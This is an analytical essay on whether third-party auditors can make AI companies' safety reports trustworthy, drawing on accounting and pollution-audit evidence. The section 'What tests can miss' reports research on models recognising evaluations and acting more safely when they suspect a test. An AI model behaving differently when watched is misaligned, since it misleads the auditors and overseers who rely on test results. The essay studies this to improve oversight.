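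Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria rather than just check the ones a company has selected, and they want audit criteria protected from gaming. Letting auditors set the criteria would reduce the company's influence, but auditors might then disagree about what makes a good report, and readers would have to learn each auditor's standards as well as each company's.

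Dividing the job would probably work better. The company would publish its capability thresholds and reporting rules before it ran the tests. The auditor would check that those criteria were suitable, decide how large an error to tolerate, and publish the tolerance only with the finished opinion, so that the company couldn't aim just below it. Readers could then see whether the auditor had been strict. The arrangement depends on the auditor being willing to set a tolerance that the client, who usually pays for the audit, may fail to meet.

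## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be independent?

An auditor who finds a material error in a safety report has to raise it with the company paying for the audit. Accountants therefore expect auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if only the evidence affects their opinion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that only the evidence affects it.

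METR's staff test their own possible conflicts of interest by writing down every detail and asking whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical essay on the field, quotes this test.

An insurer's estimate can be less accurate if either kind of independence is missing. In the earlier forecasting example, trusting a weak report too much raised an assessor's expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.63. Misplaced doubt increases the error less. Treating a report with a precision of 3 as if it had a precision of only 1 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.33. The gap would be wider if a lenient auditor had also let a slanted report through.

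### What can sway an auditor

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is its fees, especially those it hopes to earn in later years. Suppose an audit brings in $1 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the client for five more years. Letting a misleading report pass protects $5 million of income. If exposure would cost the auditor $100 million but has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected loss is $2 million, so the auditor has a financial incentive to be lenient.

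**Other business** with the client can be worth more than the audit. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and an argument over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

Familiarity can also weaken an auditor's independence. After years with one client, auditors tend to trust its staff and share their assumptions, including the mistaken ones. Some auditors also have a personal tie to the client because they recently worked there or hope to.

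An auditor of an AI company also depends on the company for access to models and records. Most AI companies can publish a safety report without an auditor's opinion, so they lose much less by refusing access than a listed company would.

These pressures can affect honest auditors too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman, Loewenstein, Moore and others, who argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In one of that group's experiments, professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved them more often than those who imagined working for an outside party.

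If the bias is unconscious, penalties for dishonesty may not reduce it much, because the auditor doesn't feel dishonest. Bias can also have more effect when the evidence is ambiguous. Liking the client is unlikely to make an auditor miscount 17 correct answers, but it might make the auditor too easily persuaded that the risk is low.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues tested whether better incentives make auditors more truthful. Since 1996, many of the state's plants with high pollution potential have needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

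Some auditors charged too little to have taken all the measurements, despite safeguards that look strict. An audit firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams need recertification every two years, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

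The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
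- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

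Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the colleges found readings in that range at only 19%. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just under the limit, because a much lower one might look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

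The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. The result also suggests that bias can be corrected even when auditors have close ties to clients. However, auditors can deceive themselves more easily when judging catastrophic risk than when measuring pollution, and many of the Gujarat auditors probably knew that their figures were false.

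Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap extreme readings.

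The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Payment from a central pool wouldn't by itself stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee, accept a bribe as well and invent the figures.

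Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started a year later. When it did, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and something else could have changed at the same time. Rotation limits and the threat of being struck off weren't enough by themselves, since the old system had both.

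The fall in bias is the most important result for outside assessors. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' readings, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that gap. In the forecasting example, a hidden bias of this kind could make an assured report worse for its readers than an unassured one.

An auditor of AI companies would face harder conditions. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks, and the regulator had a record of acting on bad readings. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. A second team could rerun an AI company's test or recount its score sheets, but it could not use a repeat measurement to check the claim that a catastrophe is unlikely.

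### Credit ratings and the reforms after Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds and other debt securities usually paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. But they had also badly misjudged the housing market, so the incentive to please issuers may explain only part of the failure.

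Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate the causes. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the team at one agency that issued ratings on bundles of debt with the team that monitored those ratings afterwards. The monitoring team, further from the business side, was more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A general failure to foresee the crash wouldn't produce either pattern.

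Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's collapse, partly to protect auditors' independence. The act limits the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, and it makes a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The lead audit partner must step aside after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the firm's audit of that company within the past year.

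Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. The European Union later required companies to change auditors, usually after ten years with the same one. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

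The PCAOB, which the Act created, inspects auditors' work. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 20% for the Big Four. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because inspectors often choose riskier audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But many of the audits fell short even though the firms knew they might be inspected.

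In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include this change. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still cited company auditors, "accredited by an independent board with government oversight", as an example for AI.

### Reputation and lawsuits

One reply is that auditors have too much to lose by compromising their independence. Andersen's collapse showed that a scandal can destroy even a very large firm, which ought to make the others careful. Forum AI, which recruits experts to evaluate AI, argues similarly in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that individuals who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to capture or pressure quietly.

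The threat of a lawsuit could have the same effect. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public about AI accountability, some respondents feared that companies would capture the auditors they hire (*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, 2024). NTIA suggested that healthy independent evaluation may depend on auditors facing some liability, while researchers may need protection from it.

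In Gujarat, though, auditors could profit from a reputation for leniency, because the plants hired them. Reputation makes auditors stricter only if the people who choose them want accurate reports, or if serious mistakes are discovered. Suppose an auditor accepts an AI company's claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. Even at the higher risk, there is a 98% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years, so the mistake would probably not damage the auditor's reputation.

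Lawsuits have a similar weakness as a check on auditors. A court needs a standard of competent work to judge an auditor against, and AI auditing has no established one. An auditor with $50 million in assets and insurance also can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so liability beyond $50 million gives it little further reason to be careful.

Both threats work better for claims that someone can check later. If an auditor falsely confirms that a company ran a test, a whistleblower could expose the auditor even if no catastrophe occurs.

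### How close are evaluators to AI companies?

In September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Besides the fee, the two companies are tied by a partnership they announced in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

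AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company and payment that depends on the findings. It would allow an ordinary fee, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets its own criteria, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part more clearly than Accenture because it takes no money from frontier AI companies. But METR can't study Anthropic's internal models without Anthropic's permission, so some operational dependence is hard to avoid.

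**Personal ties** are also common. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to someone who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said the appointment came after the investigation ended. That timing makes an actual conflict of interest less likely, but METR's own test for the appearance of a conflict is what a reasonable outsider would think on learning of the connection.

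Evaluators already have a standard, AEF-1, for disclosing ties to the companies they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has large gaps. Its checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's study of research there. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats authors' competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

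A tie to a competitor could make an evaluator too harsh. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess OpenAI from inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

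Evaluators also share funders. Bak-Coleman looked at the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and found that many depend on charities whose donors have invested in AI companies. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Donors might prefer reassuring findings because they own shares, or alarming ones because they fear a catastrophe, so we can't assume that their money makes evaluators more lenient. But if several evaluators share donors and former colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may make the same mistakes.

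The companies and safety officials whom Curi quotes reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. So a strict rule against ties to AI companies would remove some of the most competent evaluators.

Evaluators also depend on companies for time and computing power. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often have to share a single connection with a usage cap, which limits how many tests they can run. A company could weaken an evaluation by restricting access, without interfering with the evaluator's opinion, and an evaluator who complained might fear getting even less access next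 time.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. There is reason to doubt it, because Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and what they can see. METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it has sharply criticised the company's reports and kept that access. The harder problem is that outsiders might not be able to tell from a report whether an evaluator had softened a conclusion to keep its access.

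Anthropic has loosened its control over publication by giving up its veto over METR's risk analysis, but it still redacted much of the evidence in the November study. The open letter would allow only temporary redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. That rule might not have changed much in November, because a company can call most facts about the speed of its research intellectual property.

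### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Threat it mainly addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one client's fees | The company may still choose a lenient auditor |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Other business, job offers and control of access |
| Cooling-off periods | Recent jobs and quick moves to the client | Fees, family ties and shared funders |
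| An auditor of auditors | Careless or invented work | Judgments that a second team can't easily check |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Direct payment, shopping and unqualified auditors | Companies that stay out, and political pressure |
| Guaranteed access and publication | Fear of losing access, and suppressed findings | Fees and personal ties |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that AI companies would pay into and an independent body would manage. The fund would set criteria for assessors, such as a record of testing models and good internal security, and approve a set of methods. According to the plan, funding alone is not enough. If companies could still pick their assessors from the approved list, an assessor would gain from being known as easy to please.

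The Federation of American Scientists proposes to close that gap with a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors to audits. This is close to the Gujarat design but adds government oversight of the audit firms.

The fees would be opt-in, however, so a company that expected a harsh audit might stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join. The Federation also notes that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under federal oversight, but an administration that controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors were accredited or which companies they were assigned to.

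Assignment would also be difficult with so few evaluators. If only six organisations could audit a frontier company, but two had recently hired its staff, one was partly owned by a competitor and one lacked the right expertise, the clearinghouse would have two to choose from. The company could easily guess which auditors it might get and court them in advance. Funding new evaluators, which the Federation also recommends, would therefore increase auditors' independence as much as stricter conflict-of-interest rules would.

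Cooling-off periods pose the same trade-off. If AI evaluators turned *PNAS*'s 48-month disclosure window into a ban, nobody who had worked at a frontier company since December 2022 could audit that company now. This would exclude nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of how the company builds its current models. A ban of perhaps a year, combined with disclosure of older ties, would lose less expertise. The ban should also cover discussing a job with the client during an audit, since an offer may influence an auditor more than a job that ended two years ago.

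An auditor of auditors would be most useful if it repeated some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, recount the score sheets and look for results the first auditor had missed. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might add about $200,000 to the cost. The second team would need the same access as the first, so a company that controlled access could also obstruct the check.

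None of the payment schemes gives an auditor the right to see evidence. The open letter therefore calls for companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and to let them speak directly to the board. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. A voluntary promise of these terms would help, but a company could withdraw it when it mattered most, so the access terms would need to be in law or in a contract that the company can't end early.

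Auditors that companies hire under the White House accord do not automatically have any of these protections. An insurer could learn a good deal by asking each company who chose its auditor, what other business it does with the auditor, and who can end the auditor's access.

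## What can assurance not establish?

Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest will miss some errors, so a clean opinion should lower an insurer's estimate of the chance that a safety report is wrong, but not to zero. The reduction should depend mainly on what share of material misstatements the auditor catches.

Suppose the insurer starts with a 20% chance that the report contains a material misstatement. The auditor catches a share $d$ of misstatements and wrongly objects to 5% of accurate reports. After a clean opinion, the chance of a misstatement is

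$$P = \frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

| Share of misstatements the auditor catches | Chance of a misstatement after a clean opinion | Chance after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 83% |

A clean opinion from the weakest auditor hardly changes the estimate, but an objection from the same auditor raises it from 20% to 50%. An objection from a superficial audit therefore deserves more weight than a clean opinion.

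Nobody knows what share of errors any AI audit catches. There is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*), so the share probably varies a lot between auditors. METR has found errors in Anthropic's reports, but that doesn't show how many it missed. The share must also vary with the type of error. An auditor might catch nearly every miscopied score but very few missing tests.

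### Accurate reports on dangerous models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If an auditor gave the card a clean opinion, readers would have more reason to believe that the model is dangerous.

Assurance can remove only the part of the risk estimate that comes from doubt about the report. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a serious incident next year at 5% if the report is accurate and 15% if it is materially wrong. With a 20% chance of a misstatement, its overall estimate is 7%. A clean opinion lowers that to about 6% if the auditor catches 60% of misstatements, and to about 5.1% if the auditor catches 95%. Even a perfect audit could not lower it below 5%. The company would need a safer model or better safeguards to reduce it further.

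An auditor could put the company's own finding in the same sentence as the opinion, for example by writing that the card fairly describes a model that meets the Critical threshold. Someone who read only that sentence would be less likely to assume that the model is safe because the card is accurate.

### Deliberate deception

Auditors are better at finding mistakes than lies, because a company that is lying can prepare the evidence it expects the auditor to request.

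Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's main share index. In June 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had audited Wirecard for about a decade.

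Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion in cash at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that between 2016 and 2018 its auditor, EY, did not check this directly with the bank, but relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee supposedly holding the money. Fortune (2020) reported that a senior auditor at a rival firm called confirming bank balances "day-one training". EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023).

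In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for breaching its professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 Wirecard audits, The Independent reported. It also barred EY's German firm from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies for two years, though the firm could renew existing contracts (Accounting Today, *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). In October 2026, Germany's top civil court ruled that a group case against EY was inadmissible, and investors' lawyers now plan to resume individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The ruling was procedural and didn't settle whether EY is liable. The verdict in the main criminal trial in Munich is due on January 14, 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard*, 2026).

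Journalists had published allegations about Wirecard years before it collapsed. ESMA found that the German panel responsible for examining company accounts missed these warnings and did not select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for review. An outsider who read the newspapers would have had better information than one who relied on EY's audit opinions. Insurers of AI companies should keep listening to whistleblowers, journalists and outside testers after an auditor has signed off.

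We can't tell from one famous failure how often auditors miss fraud. But if they catch deception less often than honest mistakes, a clean opinion can slightly raise the estimated chance of deception. Suppose the insurer's 20% consists of a 15% chance of an honest mistake and a 5% chance of deliberate deception, and the auditor catches 80% of mistakes but only 10% of deceptions. After a clean opinion, the chance of a mistake falls to 3.6%, but the chance of deception rises to 5.4%, because deceptive reports pass this audit more often than reports in general do.

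The best remedy is evidence from someone other than the company. For Wirecard, that meant a letter from the bank. For an AI company, it could mean getting records of computing use directly from the cloud provider, or asking outside experts what ratings they gave. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors take random samples of logs and compare public documents with private ones. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. These checks have gaps too. Computing records, for example, wouldn't show that the company had dropped one panel's ratings.

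### Opinions go out of date

An audit opinion on a company's 2025 accounts still applies to those figures later, because the year is over. But an insurer reading an AI safety report wants to know the risk during the coming year, when the company may be running a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the company makes a material change to its model or safeguards. The chance that it has made none is about 51% after 13 weeks and about 26% after 26 weeks. METR's October 2026 review came out about three months after the cut-off date of the risk report it examined. At the assumed rate of change, such a review would have about an even chance of being out of date when it was published. Its conclusion might still be true of the new version, but nobody would have checked whether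 it was.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which readers would treat the report as unaudited. Anyone can understand a date, but the auditor has to guess in advance how quickly the company will change. Live certification, which lapses when the company makes a material change, avoids the guess but needs continuous checks. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

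Continuous checks work best on things that software can compare exactly, such as whether a filter is on or which version of a model is running. Brundage and colleagues note that changes in a model's behaviour may be subtle or gradual. A monitoring system might show no change in the settings while users find new ways to misuse the model.

### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can be correct about everything in an audit and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four kinds:

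- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor checks the best-known product and misses a riskier model elsewhere. Companies also run research models, previews for partners and custom versions for particular customers. Anthropic's 133 million contractor chats, which did not go through its biological weapons filters, show how this could happen. An auditor could have tested the filters on the public product, correctly found that they worked, and never learned about the contractors.
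- **Configuration drift.** The auditor checks one set-up and the public uses another. The same model can become riskier if the company gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes its standing instructions.
- **Safe components, unsafe assembly.** Each part passes its own test, but the combination is dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it works as an agent, using other software over a long period. The opposite can happen too, since strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.
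- **Boundary mismatch in security.** The company protects its public service well but leaves its internal systems exposed. A thief who copied the model from those systems could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

The obvious remedy is to publish the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and why, including whether the company refused access. An insurer should worry more about a system the company refused to show than about one the auditor had no time to examine.

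An insurer that learns from a scope statement that the audit excluded internal models still has to estimate those models' risk without help. Auditing the whole company would be better, but there is no standard method yet for combining findings on models, computing hardware and governance into one assessment of its risk. Brundage and colleagues list this problem as a subject for research.

### What tests can miss

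An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test properly and reported the right score. But how well the score measures the risk depends on how good the test is, and the science of testing AI models is immature.

Some limits are statistical. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 fair tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Over 10 million uses, that would mean 30,000 failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a company would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

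**Tests can also miss abilities.** When a tester fails to get dangerous help from a model, someone with more skill, more time or better methods might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outsiders who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss hidden abilities, and that examining the model's internal workings would reveal more of them. They do not measure how many more, and they acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into those workings.

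**Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises recent research showing that frontier models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely. But the size and direction of the effect vary between models, and one study of open models found at most a small effect on their answers.

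*SayDo* (2026) tests how safely AI models control robots. The models' written reasoning suggests that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected a test half the time during testing but never in real use, and the suspicion caused the difference, tests would show an unsafe rate of about 32% when the real rate was 39%.

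The suspicion may not have caused the difference, however, because scenarios that look like tests may also be the ones in which the danger is most obvious. The researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

Models also seem to adapt to the person they think they are talking to. Krywko describes research published in August 2026 in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

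That makes it hard to interpret a lack of evidence. *SayDo* found no sign of test recognition in summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. The model may not have suspected a test, or the summaries may have left its suspicion out. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that recognising tests involves more than one ability. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

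So far, the measured effects look too small to make test results useless, but nobody knows how much to correct for them. Having an auditor repeat a test helps little, because a model that behaves well for the company's testers may behave just as well for the auditor's. Both results would then contain the same error, and outsiders who relied on them could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

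Auditors could compare test results with records of ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random conversations doesn't help people anticipate new problems. That limitation matters most for catastrophic misuse, which an insurer wants to know about before it appears in any record. At a minimum, criteria for safety reports could require companies to disclose how often a model appeared to recognise a test, and auditors could state that their opinion covers only behaviour under test conditions.

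### What readers think an opinion means

Since the 1970s, accountants have known about what they call the "expectation gap", the difference between what readers and auditors think an audit provides. For example, many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest.

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a gap with 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Participants read a fictional electronics company's report on its water use, along with an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated their confidence that the water report was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

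The students trusted the water report less when it had only limited assurance, so they understood that limited assurance differs from reasonable assurance. But under limited assurance they were still significantly more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040). Under reasonable assurance, there was no significant gap (p = 0.665). *Evidence of an expectation gap for greenhouse gas emissions assurance* (Green and Li, 2012) had already found a gap for another kind of non-financial report.

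The 2025 result is only suggestive. The evidence that the gap depends on the level of assurance is fairly weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, or about 0.084 on a two-sided one). The auditors' confidence is also an imperfect benchmark, since they could be wrong about how reliable their own work is. Professional insurers may understand assurance better than students do, although the European analysts who paid little attention to which items an assurer had checked were professionals too.

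If the gap exists for AI, it could lead outsiders to underestimate risk. An insurer that assumed the auditor caught 95% of misstatements, when it caught only 20%, would put the chance of a misstatement after a clean opinion at 1.3% instead of 17%. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, has warned that limited assurance "may convey a false sense of comfort", as Bhaskar and colleagues note.

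The students in the experiment were more confident than the auditors, even though they could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the auditor's report, which warned that a limited engagement is much narrower. Clearer wording, the usual answer, may therefore not be enough to prevent overconfidence. People who only skim an opinion might overestimate it by more than the students did.

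In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants found reports that mixed levels of assurance harder to understand and considered the information in them less credible. If an AI company got reasonable assurance on its test scores and limited assurance on everything else, readers might doubt the scores as well. Separate opinions, each next to the claims it covers, might avoid this.

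In a review of research on the gap, Quick suggests that auditors could do more than their duties require and that readers could learn which of their expectations are unreasonable. Doing more worked in the experiment, where reasonable assurance left no significant gap. But an auditor can give reasonable assurance only where there are suitable criteria and enough evidence, which rules out many of the claims that matter most in AI. For a claim such as "the risk is low", an auditor might mislead readers less by declining to give any opinion than by giving limited assurance.

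## Does the accounting evidence carry over to AI risk, and how could that be tested?

Analysts' earnings forecasts seem to be somewhat more accurate for companies with better auditors or assured sustainability reports. But those analysts learn within months how accurate they were. People who assess the danger from AI companies mostly aren't forecasting earnings, and some will never find out whether they were right.

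### Who the outside assessors are

Insurers estimate how much they will pay in claims. Some would rather not cover AI at all, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude it. Investors estimate how a safety failure would affect the value of their shares, and regulators judge which companies need closer attention. All three mostly keep their estimates to themselves, so it is hard to know how much they disagree.

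Raters do publish their results. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on the American college scale, from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). In July 2026, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The top three companies' scores had barely changed since the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28, and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

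These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not how likely it is to cause harm. A careful company with a very capable model could be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the claims of the companies it grades and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. An auditor who confirmed a report would therefore confirm what the graders had already assumed. The company's grade might still rise, because independent review of safety evaluations is one of the index's 37 indicators.

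Forecasters come closer to providing what an insurer needs because they give probabilities, but the panels described below estimated the danger from AI in general rather than from a particular company.

### How much they disagree

The seven graders probably disagree, but the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes only the average. Comparing the institute's index with other ratings would only partly make up for the missing grades, because the ratings can share sources. The index's section on safety frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, so the two would agree in part for that reason.

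The evidence on forecasters is much better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts. Differences between the experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Agreement among the experts would therefore have removed only about half of the uncertainty.

The experts disagreed widely even on questions with a clear answer. A quarter gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

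The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the same panel's forecasts of AI disasters, made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in past forecasting tournaments, gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

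*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Their median answer was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures that the median does not reflect.

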